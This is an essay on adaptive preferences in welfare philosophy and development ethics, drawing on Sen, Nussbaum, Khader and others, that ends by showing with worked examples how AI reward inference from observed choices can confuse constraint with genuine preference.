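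which gives him eight loaves and her four. She has agreed to this division and may have no complaint about it, but she eats half as much as he does. Her husband need not have threatened her or even known that she saw things this way.

Sen thought population figures showed some of the harm. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 93 in India. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's. Surveys of satisfaction can't include these women because only living people can answer them.

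### Well-being and agency

Sen proposed measuring well-being by capabilities instead of satisfaction. Capabilities are the real opportunities people have to do or be things they have reason to value. His examples include being well nourished, being able to read, and being able to appear in public without shame. He included the capability to be happy, but did not accept happiness as the measure of all the others.

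This conclusion is about how to measure well-being, and it does not justify overruling a person's choices. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all her goals, including those that don't benefit her. A doctor who volunteers in an epidemic may achieve her goal of treating patients but die of the disease. The schoolgirl might want to marry early so that her family can afford to keep her brothers at school. If she does so and the brothers graduate, she has achieved something she cared about, though her own well-being may have suffered greatly.

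An adviser who knows only that early marriage would be bad for a girl's health knows something about her well-being, but he would need a separate argument about when anyone may interfere with such a choice to justify stopping her. Sen's argument doesn't provide one. It does count against a government report that described the village girls as flourishing because they got the marriages they wanted.

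### What widows and widowers said about their health

Sen's best-known figures come from a survey of Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, taken a year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published it as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen reported that 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widows chose "indifferent", compared with 45.6 per cent of the widowers.

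Subtracting those answers leaves 2.9 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows who said they were definitely ill. Almost all of the difference between the men and the women is therefore in the vaguer answer, which depends most on what a person regards as normal. Sen inferred that the widows had come to expect so little that they saw nothing in their condition worth reporting.

There are other possible explanations. Widowers in India could remarry much more easily than widows, so the men who were still widowers may have been older and sicker. Some widows may have known they were unwell but not said so in front of relatives they depended on, in which case they falsified their answers. The percentages don't show that the widows were sicker than they said, though Sen describes families in which women get less food and medical attention than men.

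### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

In *Health*, an editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, Sen (2002) compares how much illness people in different Indian states report with how long they live. He accepts that a person who feels pain is in pain, whatever her doctor thinks. But a person with a cough can't tell just from how she feels whether medicine could have prevented it, and if everyone she knows has a cough, she may think it normal.

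In Kerala, nearly all young people could read and life expectancy was about 74 years, the highest in India. Its people also reported far more illness than people elsewhere in India, even when Sen compared people of the same age. Bihar had poor schools and clinics and low life expectancy, but its people reported some of the least illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans for the same diseases. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Bihar was healthier than Kerala, and Kerala healthier than the United States.

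Much of this pattern has lasted. Mukherjee (2024) reports in *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar* that Bihar and Assam had the lowest rate of reported illness in the 2017–18 national survey, at 25 per 1,000 people. By then Bihar ranked eighth among the major states in men's life expectancy but sixteenth in women's, so Sen's contrast now fits the women better. Keralans may also report illnesses that people elsewhere would ignore. Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people* attributes Kerala's high rate mainly to its residents' awareness of disease, and says that they report even minor illnesses at once.

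A better test compares people's reports of their own health with medical examinations or measurements of the same people. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, found that high blood pressure and lung disease were substantially more common in India than people reported. But people can miss an illness without having low expectations. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and earlier research, mostly in rich countries, had also found large gaps between reported and measured disease.

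It is also unclear whether poorer Indians report less illness than richer ones. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness even though poorer ones die younger, as Sen would expect. But *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* found that Indians with no education reported more illness, and worse health overall, than the most educated. Differences in reported illness between states may partly reflect how many doctors there are to diagnose it.

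The health surveys are evidence of what people believe about their health. A woman in Bihar who thinks her cough is normal may want to be healthy just as much as a woman in Kerala does. The surveys therefore support Sen's view that deprived people can misjudge their own condition, but they don't directly show that deprivation makes people want less.

### Women village leaders in West Bengal

A 1993 law reserved the leadership of some Indian village councils for women, and officials chose the councils at random. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), Lori Beaman and colleagues used 8,453 surveys of parents and of children aged 11 to 15 in 495 villages in West Bengal. The researchers asked both groups how far the children should go in school, when they should marry and what work they should do.

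In villages where the leader's post was not reserved for a woman, parents had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters, and boys had higher ambitions than girls. In villages that had to have a woman leader for two terms, this gap was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among children. The gap in education between boys and girls disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework. Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job opportunities had changed, so they concluded that the leaders had mostly served as role models.

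Because the villages with women leaders were chosen at random, they are unlikely to have had more ambitious girls to begin with. The study therefore supports Sen's claim that people fit their desires to what seems feasible, and it suggests that this process can reverse within about ten years. However, about two thirds of the gap among children remained, which may reflect other obstacles, or preferences unrelated to obstacles.

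The girls' aspirations might have changed because they came to want something new, or because they now thought they could get what they had always wanted. For example, a girl who had always preferred a government post to marriage might say so only after seeing a woman in charge. An adviser might not need to know which had happened, since in either case the girl had lacked an example of a different life.

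### Vasanti and Jayamma

Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, based much of her discussion on two women she had met in India. Vasanti, from Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who drank, gambled and beat her. In a passage that Breakey quotes, Nussbaum says that Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left him and, with a loan from a women's organisation, set up on her own. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. The kiln paid men more for lighter work and promoted only men, and Jayamma didn't protest because she assumed this was how things were.

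Nussbaum draws a stronger political conclusion than Sen does in his argument about measurement. In the abstract of *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she says that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and that her list of central capabilities goes against what many women seem to want. She thinks her approach avoids paternalism to some extent, because the state would aim to give people capabilities without making them use those capabilities. On her view, Jayamma should have been able to get a promotion and free to turn it down.

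Nussbaum concedes that some difficulty remains, because her idea of choice emphasises critical reasoning and many people don't reason about their lives in that way. If a woman turned down a promotion simply because her mother would have, Nussbaum would have to decide whether that was the kind of choice she meant to protect.

### Did their preferences change?

Harriet Baber objected in 2007 that women like Vasanti and Jayamma hadn't adapted their preferences at all. They had made the best of bad options, and would have preferred better ones. Suppose Jayamma ranks three possibilities:

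$$\text{equal pay} \;\succ\; \text{her present job} \;\succ\; \text{no job},$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If her employer offers only the present job or none, she takes the job. Her choice shows that she prefers it to unemployment, but nothing about how she ranks it against equal pay.

If Baber is right, someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one prefers can still say Jayamma is badly off, because she never got what she most preferred. Vasanti's story fits this reading well, since she left her husband in the end. Jayamma's fits it less clearly, because someone who never protests may privately rank equal pay first or may never have thought about it.

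Breakey agrees with Baber that Vasanti didn't come to prefer the abuse, and he calls her state resignation. A resigned person still wants something but has learned either that nothing she does will get it or that her wants don't matter. A reformer should therefore use argument and evidence to challenge her belief that abuse is women's lot, and can do so while respecting her preferences.

This seems right about Vasanti, and it defends preference satisfaction as a theory of welfare, but it is little help to anyone who has to measure welfare. A visitor to the kiln could see Jayamma go to work each morning and hear her say she had no complaints. The visitor would conclude she was doing well without asking how she ranked options she had never had, which is the mistake Sen was warning against.

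### When adapting is wise

Sometimes people really stop wanting what they can't have, and they may be better off for it. Nussbaum's example is a child who gives up wishing to fly. Breakey calls such a change Hellenistic adaptation, because the Stoics and Epicureans both taught that desires people can't satisfy make them miserable. The fox goes wrong because, besides no longer wanting the grapes, he decides without any evidence that they are sour.

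Breakey gives three main arguments for this kind of adaptation. It spares people disappointment and anxiety, it prompts them to ask what is worth wanting, and it can make them freer, because anyone who controls what a person badly wants has power over that person. He doesn't require the change to be fully deliberate, which is his main disagreement with Elster. A man who burns old photographs to get over a lover hasn't trained himself like a Stoic, but he has some idea of what he is doing, and Breakey sees no reason to deny him autonomy. Breakey also counts someone who hardly notices the change as a Hellenistic adapter, but it is harder to see why that person should be considered autonomous.

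Breakey allows that such adaptation can be misguided. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus wrote that men flattered girls from the age of fourteen, and that the girls, seeing no other use for themselves, began to put all their hopes in their looks. Breakey suggests that they had adapted to what they thought would make them happy without knowing what else could. He doubts that a girl would keep such a preference if she examined it knowing the facts. The schoolgirl who underestimates her chance of a post is in a similar position, unlike her friend, who has the facts right.

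Breakey thinks that even when someone has adapted wisely, her preference is a poor reason to distribute opportunities in a particular way, because other people may not share her circumstances. It is still a good reason to respect what she agrees to in her own life. On this view, the friend's wish to marry would be a reason to let her marry when she is old enough, but not a reason for the school to stop offering scholarships to younger girls. If she went on to claim that office work is wrong for all women, including her daughters, she would be reasoning like the fox.

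None of this contradicts Sen's argument, because he had already said that it makes good sense for deprived people to moderate their desires. If a woman can get no more than 1,000 calories, she can be wise to want only 1,100 and still be hungry.

Dale Dorsey went further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argued that adaptation alone never explains why a preference should count for less. When an adaptive preference looks suspicious, it has some other flaw, which preferences formed in other ways can also have. Suppose two women prefer village life to university, one because she changed her mind after a university rejected her, and the other because she grew up with an aunt who praised the village. If both now know the facts and are content, it is hard to say why only the first woman's preference should count for less. If both wrongly believe that a degree costs ten times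 its actual price, both preferences are suspect, even though only the first woman's is adaptive.

Dorsey is persuasive about what makes a preference defective. But adaptation can still be a useful warning sign, since people have often had little reason to learn about options that were closed to them. Elster's complaint about the fence also still holds. The university can't defend rejecting the first woman by pointing out that she no longer wants to come.

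### The charge of adaptation and disability

Many disabled people disagree with the assumption, common among people without disabilities, that a serious disability makes life much worse. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities and found that 54.3 per cent of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. A sceptic can explain this as adaptation and conclude that such testimony is weak evidence of how good their lives are.

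Elizabeth Barnes rejected that inference in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). To show that disabled people have merely adapted to something bad, a sceptic must already know that disability is bad, but their testimony was supposed to help settle that question. The same reasoning would let a hostile majority dismiss any contented minority. For example, someone in a society that treats gay people badly could say that those who are glad to be gay have adapted to a misfortune. Most people would now reply that the misfortune is how others treat them.

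Barnes's objection is much weaker against Sen's examples from India. Sen can point to undernourishment and early death, which almost everyone considers harmful and which he can measure without asking people how satisfied they are. The schoolgirl's case falls in between. Early marriage can bring health risks that an adviser could document, but thoughtful people disagree about whether a life centred on a family is worse than a life in government. An adviser who called her preference adaptive because he thought family life second-best would be making the mistake Barnes describes.

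### How far do poor people adapt?

The economist David Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (2009), reviewed the evidence that poor people lower their desires and found it mixed. He had earlier asked people in two poor South African communities what makes a good life, and they could describe one well beyond their means. Many of the things they wanted, such as jobs, housing and education, are also things Sen and Nussbaum recommend. Tania Burchardt (2005) followed people in Britain for up to ten years and found that they got used to rising incomes more readily than to falling ones. This counts against the view that people adapt quickly to hardship, but it may not apply to people who have been poor all their lives, because they have no better time to compare it with.

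People in poor countries also rate their lives much lower on average than people in rich ones do, so poverty doesn't make everyone content, but Sen's argument doesn't require it to. In the calorie example, if both women had adapted halfway ($t = 0.5$), the one with 1,000 calories would be 67 per cent satisfied and the one with 1,600 would be 89 per cent satisfied. Both figures would be too high, but the women would still be in the right order. The order came out wrong earlier because one woman had adapted far more than the other. Mixed evidence therefore helps Sen's critics less than it seems to, since a researcher who doesn't know how much each person has adapted can't correct for it.

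## Which preferences to discount

Anyone correcting for adaptation has to work out whose preferences have adapted and how much to discount them. Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests. A government can use a fairly rough test to interpret a survey, because some of the mistakes will cancel out, but an adviser who uses the same test on the schoolgirl has to be right about her in particular.

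### Informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, thinks ethics and welfare economics should be based on people's informed preferences instead of their actual ones. Suppose Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A, because he would prefer it if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it.

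The philosopher Richard Brandt had proposed a different test in 1979, based on a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly pictures what will happen if she satisfies a desire and if she doesn't. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives. Harsanyi objects that a drug addict's craving might survive any amount of this, even if the addict has concluded that he would be better off without the drug. In that case, Harsanyi would go by the addict's considered judgement, since the procedure shows only how persistent the craving is.

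Harsanyi's test leaves a person's own priorities in place. In another of his examples, Peter is talented at both mathematics and history, and chooses history. An observer might rightly think that Peter misjudged his ability or his chances of a job. But if Peter doesn't care which subject is the higher calling, nobody can say he chose wrongly on the grounds that mathematics is the higher one. By the same reasoning, the adviser may correct the schoolgirl's estimate of her chances of a government post, but may not tell her that governing is nobler than raising children.

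The test doesn't remove the effects of upbringing, though. Harsanyi accepts that when two people have the same facts, any remaining difference between their preferences comes from their innate drives, their experiences and the social influences on them. The test therefore counts the preference of the schoolgirl's well-informed friend in full, even if the friend wants to marry only because every woman she knows married early.

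Some information is also of little use without training. The philosopher James Griffin imagined someone who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Harsanyi replies that this person has an informed preference for caviar with a trained palate and no liking for it without one. That answer works for caviar, but the friend is a harder case. She might prefer office work if she had six more years of school, and marriage if she didn't. Both preferences would be informed, and the school can't use the test to decide which to act on.

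Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that an informed preference, meaning what people would want if they knew more, may be one that nobody has, so a policy that satisfies it can leave people dissatisfied. They add that finding out people's informed preferences takes institutions, and that those institutions will change what people want. For example, to find out what village girls would want if they knew about government posts, a careers office would have to tell them about the posts.

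### Malice and envy

Harsanyi also excludes some fully informed preferences. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. This exclusion depends on harm to others, not on a preference's origin. A woman's love of reading therefore gets full weight even if she loves it because her father drilled her in it, while a man's enjoyment of humiliating his neighbours gets none, even if he discovered it without anyone's influence.

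If the men who hold the village's offices want the schoolgirl married because they resent clever women, an adviser can ignore their wish without knowing how she formed her own. What he should do is less clear if they sincerely think villages are better off without women in office. Sen and Williams doubt that any formal rule could pick out the antisocial preferences. A rule against preferences that oppose other people's preferences, for example, would exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy.

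### Real alternatives

Another test is whether a person would keep her preference if she had real alternatives. Elster discusses a version of it in the same collection, using Sen's example of a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city but might like it once there. He could like it because he had learned what city life offers, or merely because he had got used to it. To find out, one could send him back to the farm. If he still preferred the city, he had probably learned something. If he went back to preferring the farm, his preferences depended only on where he was living, so they couldn't help decide where he should live. Elster notes that a lasting change doesn't prove that someone has learned anything, because addiction can last too.

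The test has some experimental support, since girls in West Bengal raised their aspirations after seeing women lead their villages. It also gives weight to experience, which reading facts can't replace. But the schoolgirl can't live through a marriage and then return to her life before it. Elster saw another problem with trying out every alternative. He thought people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would know more when choosing between town and country, but would have less character.

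It is also hard to tell when an alternative is real. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes research by Burchardt on British sixteen-year-olds, in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed in full-time education even though they were able to. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still preferred to be subordinate to men after getting small loans, and proposes that this was because they needed recognition from other people. If that is right, the loans gave them money but no other way to be respected, so their choice doesn't show what they would want if they had both.

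### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum judges preferences against a list of central capabilities, which avoids guessing what anyone would choose. The ten in *Women and Human Development* (2000) are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. In LibreTexts' summary, a preference to go without one of these is adaptive if injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed it. Nussbaum holds that adults may decline to use a capability, but that the state may require more of children, including school attendance.

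With a list, an official can object to wife-beating without having to prove what the wives would have wanted in other circumstances. But Harsanyi would ask why the list should override a woman's own informed preferences, and he doubted that anyone could rationally justify such a standard. His doubt seems more reasonable about play than about food, because few people would treat hunger as a matter of taste.

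The freedom to decline also means that adaptation can still affect what people choose. Robeyns points out that a woman may have a capability but believe either that she doesn't have it or that she ought not to use it. The schoolgirl could have a place at a good school but think such places are for other girls. An official who checked only whether she had the place would record her staying at home as a free choice.

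### Khader and basic flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader wrote her 2011 book on adaptive preferences for development workers who have to decide whether to try to change what people want. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she counts a preference as adaptive if:

- it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- it formed under conditions that don't favour basic flourishing; and
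- we believe that people might give it up if they examined it and lived under better conditions.

A few pages later, as LibreTexts quotes her, she replaces the last condition with the judgement that the person would not have formed the preference under better conditions. The two versions can give different results. A sixty-year-old woman might have become a doctor if she had grown up elsewhere, but nothing may now persuade her to want a different life. Her preference could be adaptive under the later version but not the earlier one. The earlier version seems more useful to a development worker because it depends on whether talking could help.

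Khader treats the finding that a preference meets these conditions as the start of a discussion. She deliberately leaves "basic flourishing" vague, and the worker and the people concerned decide together what it requires in their case. She also warns of three mistakes. One is to assume that people who are making the best of bad options prefer those options, as Baber thought Nussbaum had done with Jayamma. Another is to overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV with her husband because refusing him would endanger her income and safety. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

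*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and marries her off because the girl will survive only if her husband has money. The paper argues that forced trade-offs like this aren't adaptive preferences. If the schoolgirl's parents are in that position, an adviser won't help them by lecturing them about the role of women, because they need food.

Khader's test is less intrusive than the others, but it settles fewer cases. If the friend wants to marry at twenty and is healthy, her wish is consistent with basic flourishing, and Khader gives no reason to question it. Someone who thinks the village has wronged her by never showing her any other way to live will find the test too lenient.

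### Sen and public reasoning

Sen never adopted Nussbaum's list. In a 2004 article, he accepted lists of capabilities but objected to a single fixed list drawn up by theorists without public discussion. He wanted each society to decide through open debate which capabilities matter, and to be able to revise its decision. A preference for going without schooling would then count for less if the reasons for it proved weak in that debate.

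This seems right about who should decide, but LibreTexts notes that a group brought up to expect little may leave a capability off its own list because its members think they could never have it. People may also keep quiet in public, as the schoolgirl does when her uncle is listening. Sen partly answers this in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he recalls Adam Smith's remark that the ancient Greeks, philosophers included, accepted the killing of newborn infants. Smith concluded that people should look at their customs as those who live far away would see them. Outsiders can raise a question that nobody in the village would think of, though they may know too little about the village to answer it.

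### Four cases

| Test | Schoolgirl who wants to marry early | Monk who renounces wealth | Person content with a disability | Person who wants a job the economy doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Discount if the true odds of a post would change her mind | Count if he knows what he gave up | Count, since she knows this life better than most judges | Count if she knows what life without a job is like |
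| Real alternatives | Discount if she would choose school after seeing women in office | Count if he could leave and stays | Count if she would turn down a cure, though often none exists | Count if she would still work with a secure income and no stigma |
| Central capabilities | Keep her in school while she is a child | Count, since he has the opportunity and declines it | Count, but build the ramp anyway | Keep work open to those who want it |
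| Basic flourishing | Talk to her if marriage threatens her health | No concern unless he is starving | No concern about difference alone | No concern unless the job harms her |
| Public reasoning | Let girls and women argue about what girls need | Let him explain himself, without having to convert anyone | Make sure disabled people take part | Hear from people who live well without jobs |

Elster distinguishes adaptation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, from deliberately removing one's own options, as people do when they marry to make leaving harder. A monk who takes a vow of poverty gives up the option of getting rich, so his preference explains his lack of options instead of resulting from it. But Elster adds that the order can reverse over time. After forty years in a monastery, the monk's lack of interest in money may result from his being unable to have any, even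 though he first gave it up for good reasons.

### The desire for paid work

In *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, Cholbi (2018) considers a future in which machines do most of the work and governments can't find jobs for everyone who wants one. He argues that policymakers should discount the desire to work, or at least treat it as problematic, because it is very likely adaptive.

By his definition, an adaptive preference forms under unjust conditions. He thinks the conditions of paid work are often unjust, because many jobs pay too little to live on, employers watch and restrict their staff in ways that people wouldn't accept from a government, and nearly everyone has to work to live decently. But people can also form good preferences under unjust conditions, so he looks for signs that the injustice produced the preference.

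One sign is that the alternatives have become unthinkable. A worker might know that some people live without jobs but feel that such a life isn't for him. The other sign, which Cholbi calls underdetermination, is that someone's overall judgement goes beyond what her judgements about the details support. In a 2008 survey, 51 per cent of American workers were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, yet fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any one of six features: hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income. In a later American survey, more than half of respondents reported unpleasant and potentially hazardous conditions, while four in five found their work meaningful in some way. Cholbi thinks only powerful social conditioning could make people want something they find so unsatisfactory in practice.

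These surveys are weaker evidence than he suggests. Someone who isn't "very satisfied" with her pension may still be fairly satisfied with it. The six features also leave out much of what people like about their jobs, such as company, skill and being useful to others. A teacher could complain about all six and still love teaching, just as a mother could complain about the nights, the noise and the laundry and still be glad she had children. The mother's complaints wouldn't show that society had tricked her into wanting a family.

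Cholbi himself mentions that lottery winners and retired people often keep working when they hardly need the money, so they seem to want to work even when they have a real alternative. He could answer that a lottery winner is still ashamed to be idle, and that a real alternative would have to be respectable as well as affordable. This answer is fair, but it makes his claim hard to check, because almost no society has offered people a respected life without work.

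Calling a preference adaptive can also benefit those who would otherwise be expected to satisfy it. Suppose a company replaces its clerks with machines, and a government that can't find them other jobs decides that their wish to work was adaptive. The government then has less reason to help them. If the clerks' grandchildren never think of wanting jobs because there are none, their contentment may be adaptive too. On Cholbi's definition, that would depend on whether they lived under just conditions and could still imagine working.

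His practical advice is milder than his conclusion. He wants a "soft landing" with shorter working weeks, earlier retirement, and benefits that don't depend on having or seeking a job. People who love their work could accept most of these reforms, and so could people who think the desire to work should count in full. The reforms would also gradually provide the missing evidence by showing how many people still want jobs when they can respectably do without them.

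### The cost of error

Suppose that 20 of the 100 girls in a district have an adaptive preference for early marriage, and that a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time in each group. It flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 girls it flags therefore don't have an adaptive preference. In general, if a share $p$ of people have adaptive preferences and the test is right with probability $a$ in both groups, the share of flags that are correct is

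$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

If only 5 girls in 100 had adaptive preferences, the same test would flag 4 of them and 19 girls without such preferences, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Nobody knows the true share in any real village, and Clark found only mixed evidence that poor people lower their desires at all.

An adviser who used no test and believed all 100 girls would be wrong about 20 of them. With the test, he would also be wrong about 20, the 4 he missed and the 16 he wrongly flagged. So the test is worth using only if wrongly doubting a girl does less harm than wrongly believing one. Let $F$ be the harm of a false alarm and $M$ the harm of taking an adaptive preference at face value. If the adviser can fully help every girl he rightly flags, the test does better when

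$$16F + 4M < 20M, \quad \text{that is, when } F < M.$$

How large $F$ is depends on what happens to a girl after the test flags her. Suppose $M$ is 10, so believing everyone does a total harm of 200. If a flagged girl gets a conversation and a trip to the capital, a false alarm might only give her a dull afternoon, so let $F$ be 1. Even if the trip helps only half of the 16 girls it should help, the total harm is $16 + 120 = 136$. If the adviser instead stops every flagged girl from marrying, $F$ might be 12 for those who knew their own minds, and the total rises to $192 + 40 = 232$, which is worse than believing everyone. So a test may be accurate enough to decide whom to invite on a trip but far too inaccurate to decide who may marry.

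### Paternalism and silencing

Discounting a preference in a welfare survey interferes with nobody, but an official may then act on the discount. Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds of paternalism. Positive paternalism uses force to stop people from damaging themselves, and he would allow it only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously harm innocent bystanders. Negative paternalism only withholds help, and he thinks people are generally free to do that. For example, he may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but he has no right to use force to stop the alcoholic from drinking.

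By this distinction, the adviser could refuse to draft the schoolgirl's letter of withdrawal but could not lock her in the classroom if she were an adult. But if nobody else in the village can write the letter, his refusal may have the same effect as locking her in.

Discounting can also reduce the influence of the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a village has to choose how to spend a grant. Sixty women want a wedding hall, and forty men want a road to their fields. An official decides that the women's preference is adaptive and thinks they would otherwise have wanted a girls' school. He gives their preference half weight, so the men win by 40 to 30 and the village gets the road. The discount halved the women's influence without adding any support for the school.

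The tests are also more likely to flag the preferences of the oppressed than those of people who benefit from oppression. The schoolgirl's brother may have learned to want to be headman in exactly the way she learned to want to be a wife. But nobody thinks to test his ambition, because it is good for him, he would keep it whatever alternatives he had, and it fits any list of capabilities.

Khader answers the charge of silencing by arguing that a development worker who suspects a woman has an adaptive preference should talk with her more, and should assume that she has reasons. Khader thinks people rarely stop wanting everything that is good for them, so a worker can build on what they still want. She also refuses to call such women less than autonomous, because that would treat them, and not their poverty, as the problem. Some critics call any intervention cultural imperialism, and Khader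 replies that her idea of flourishing is too minimal to belong to one culture.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks part of this reply rests on a bad argument. It may be disrespectful or useless to tell a woman that her preference isn't autonomous, but that doesn't show that the preference is autonomous. The objection is sound, although a development worker could follow Khader's advice without settling whether the preference is autonomous. Khader also admits that some people still don't want to flourish after a long and respectful conversation. For such cases, the reviewer suggests considering how their preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. That would shift the concern from where a preference came from to the harm it does, as Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences does. But nearly every ordinary choice reinforces some custom, so this reason could justify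 interfering with almost anyone.

### Who may judge

Anyone who applies a test also has preferences that other people shaped. An adviser who grew up in the capital may think a career is obviously better than a household because everyone he admires has a career. Harsanyi acknowledges part of this problem. Nobody has direct access to the correct information, so in practice a judge works out what a person would want if she shared his beliefs. Two judges with different beliefs will therefore attribute different informed preferences to the same girl. If she applied the test using her own beliefs, her informed preferences would be the ones she already has.

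Harsanyi suggests relying on knowledgeable people. When most of them value something that doesn't interest a person, she would probably value it too if she knew more. But few people know both what it is like to keep house in the village and what it is like to hold office. The opinions of the few women who have done both deserve extra weight, although those who left the village may have disliked it more than most from the start.

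Having more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 girls have adaptive preferences, and two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag 128 girls who have adaptive preferences and 32 who don't. A school that acts only when both judges flag a girl will then be right four times in five, compared with half the time if it relied on one judge. But if both judges went to the same university, they may misjudge the same girls, in which case the second opinion adds little. This is a good reason to include a judge from the village, even one who approves of early marriage.

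Judges may still usually be right, since a shaped opinion can be correct, but they should ask themselves the same questions. A judge might ask whether he would still prize a career if he had lived in a village where people respected him without one. He can also give the questions to the schoolgirl, who could find out what the posts require and spend a month in the capital before she decides. This avoids overruling her, even if she gets the answer wrong. She will also bear the consequences, and she knows things about her family and her future husband that no judge does.

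## What an AI system can learn from choices made under constraint

A human adviser can talk to the schoolgirl for a month before deciding what she wants, but an AI system often has only a record of choices, hers and other people's. Inferring preferences from such a record is called reward inference, and most versions treat a choice as evidence that the person liked that option better than the others. But the record looks the same whether a girl stays at home because she wants to or because her family would punish her for studying.

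### From choices to rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known technique for reward inference, in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with methods that economists developed separately for the same purpose. Both approaches assume that people try to get as much reward as they can over time, given what they believe, and look for the rewards that best explain their choices. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps. Its developers estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and their recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

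A system could instead copy what people do without assuming anything about what they want, but this works only while circumstances stay the same. An adviser that copied the village's past choices would keep sending girls home even after the government started paying for their schooling.

People don't pick the best option every time, so reward inference needs a rule for their mistakes. The usual rule, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option $c$ proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

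$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best one. With two options and a given $\beta$, the probability that she picks each one depends only on the difference between their utilities.

Economists instead interpret the same formula to mean that the person always chooses the best option, but her choices look partly random because the observer can't see everything she takes into account. That works well enough if the things the observer misses push her one way as often as the other, but a threat from her uncle always pushes her the same way.

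Developers of chatbots use this rule when they train on human feedback. People compare two answers, A and B, and a program called a reward model learns scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ that fit their verdicts:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

If people prefer answer A to answer B three times in four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Developers typically pool the ratings of many people, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out. If most raters think village girls ought to marry, an answer that helps the schoolgirl leave school may get a high score, whatever she would have said about it.

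### Four girls who mostly choose home

Set $\beta$ to 1, and take a girl who values staying at home at 1 and studying at 0. Nobody would punish her for studying. She picks home with probability

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} = 0.73.$$

A second girl values studying at 1 and home at 0, but she expects a penalty of 2 from her family if she studies. Studying is therefore worth $1 - 2 = -1$ to her, and she picks home with probability

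$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-1}} = 0.73.$$

A system that starts by assigning the two explanations equal probability will still do so after a thousand such choices, because each choice is equally probable under both. If its designers start it at nine to one in favour of the first explanation, it will stay there. If they never thought of penalties at all, it will assign a higher and higher probability to girls liking to stay at home.

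If the family drops the penalty, the second girl picks home with probability 0.27, while the first still picks it with probability 0.73. A system that had data on their choices from before and after the change could tell the two girls apart.

A third girl used to feel as the second one does, but her preference has adapted. She now values studying at −1 for its own sake and home at 0, and she no longer thinks about what her family would do. She also picks home with probability 0.73, and she continues to do so after the penalty ends, at least at first. The system therefore can't distinguish her from the first girl, who would have wanted to stay at home anyway.

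The fourth girl values home at 1 and a government post at 10, but she mistakenly thinks she has no chance of a post, so studying is worth nothing to her. If she learned that her chance was one in five, studying would be worth 2 to her, and she too would pick home with probability 0.27. The other girls already know their chances.

| Girl | Picks home now | Once the penalty is gone | Once she knows her chances |
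|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay at home | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Wants to study but fears the penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Has adapted to the penalty | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Wrongly thinks she has no chance of a post | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

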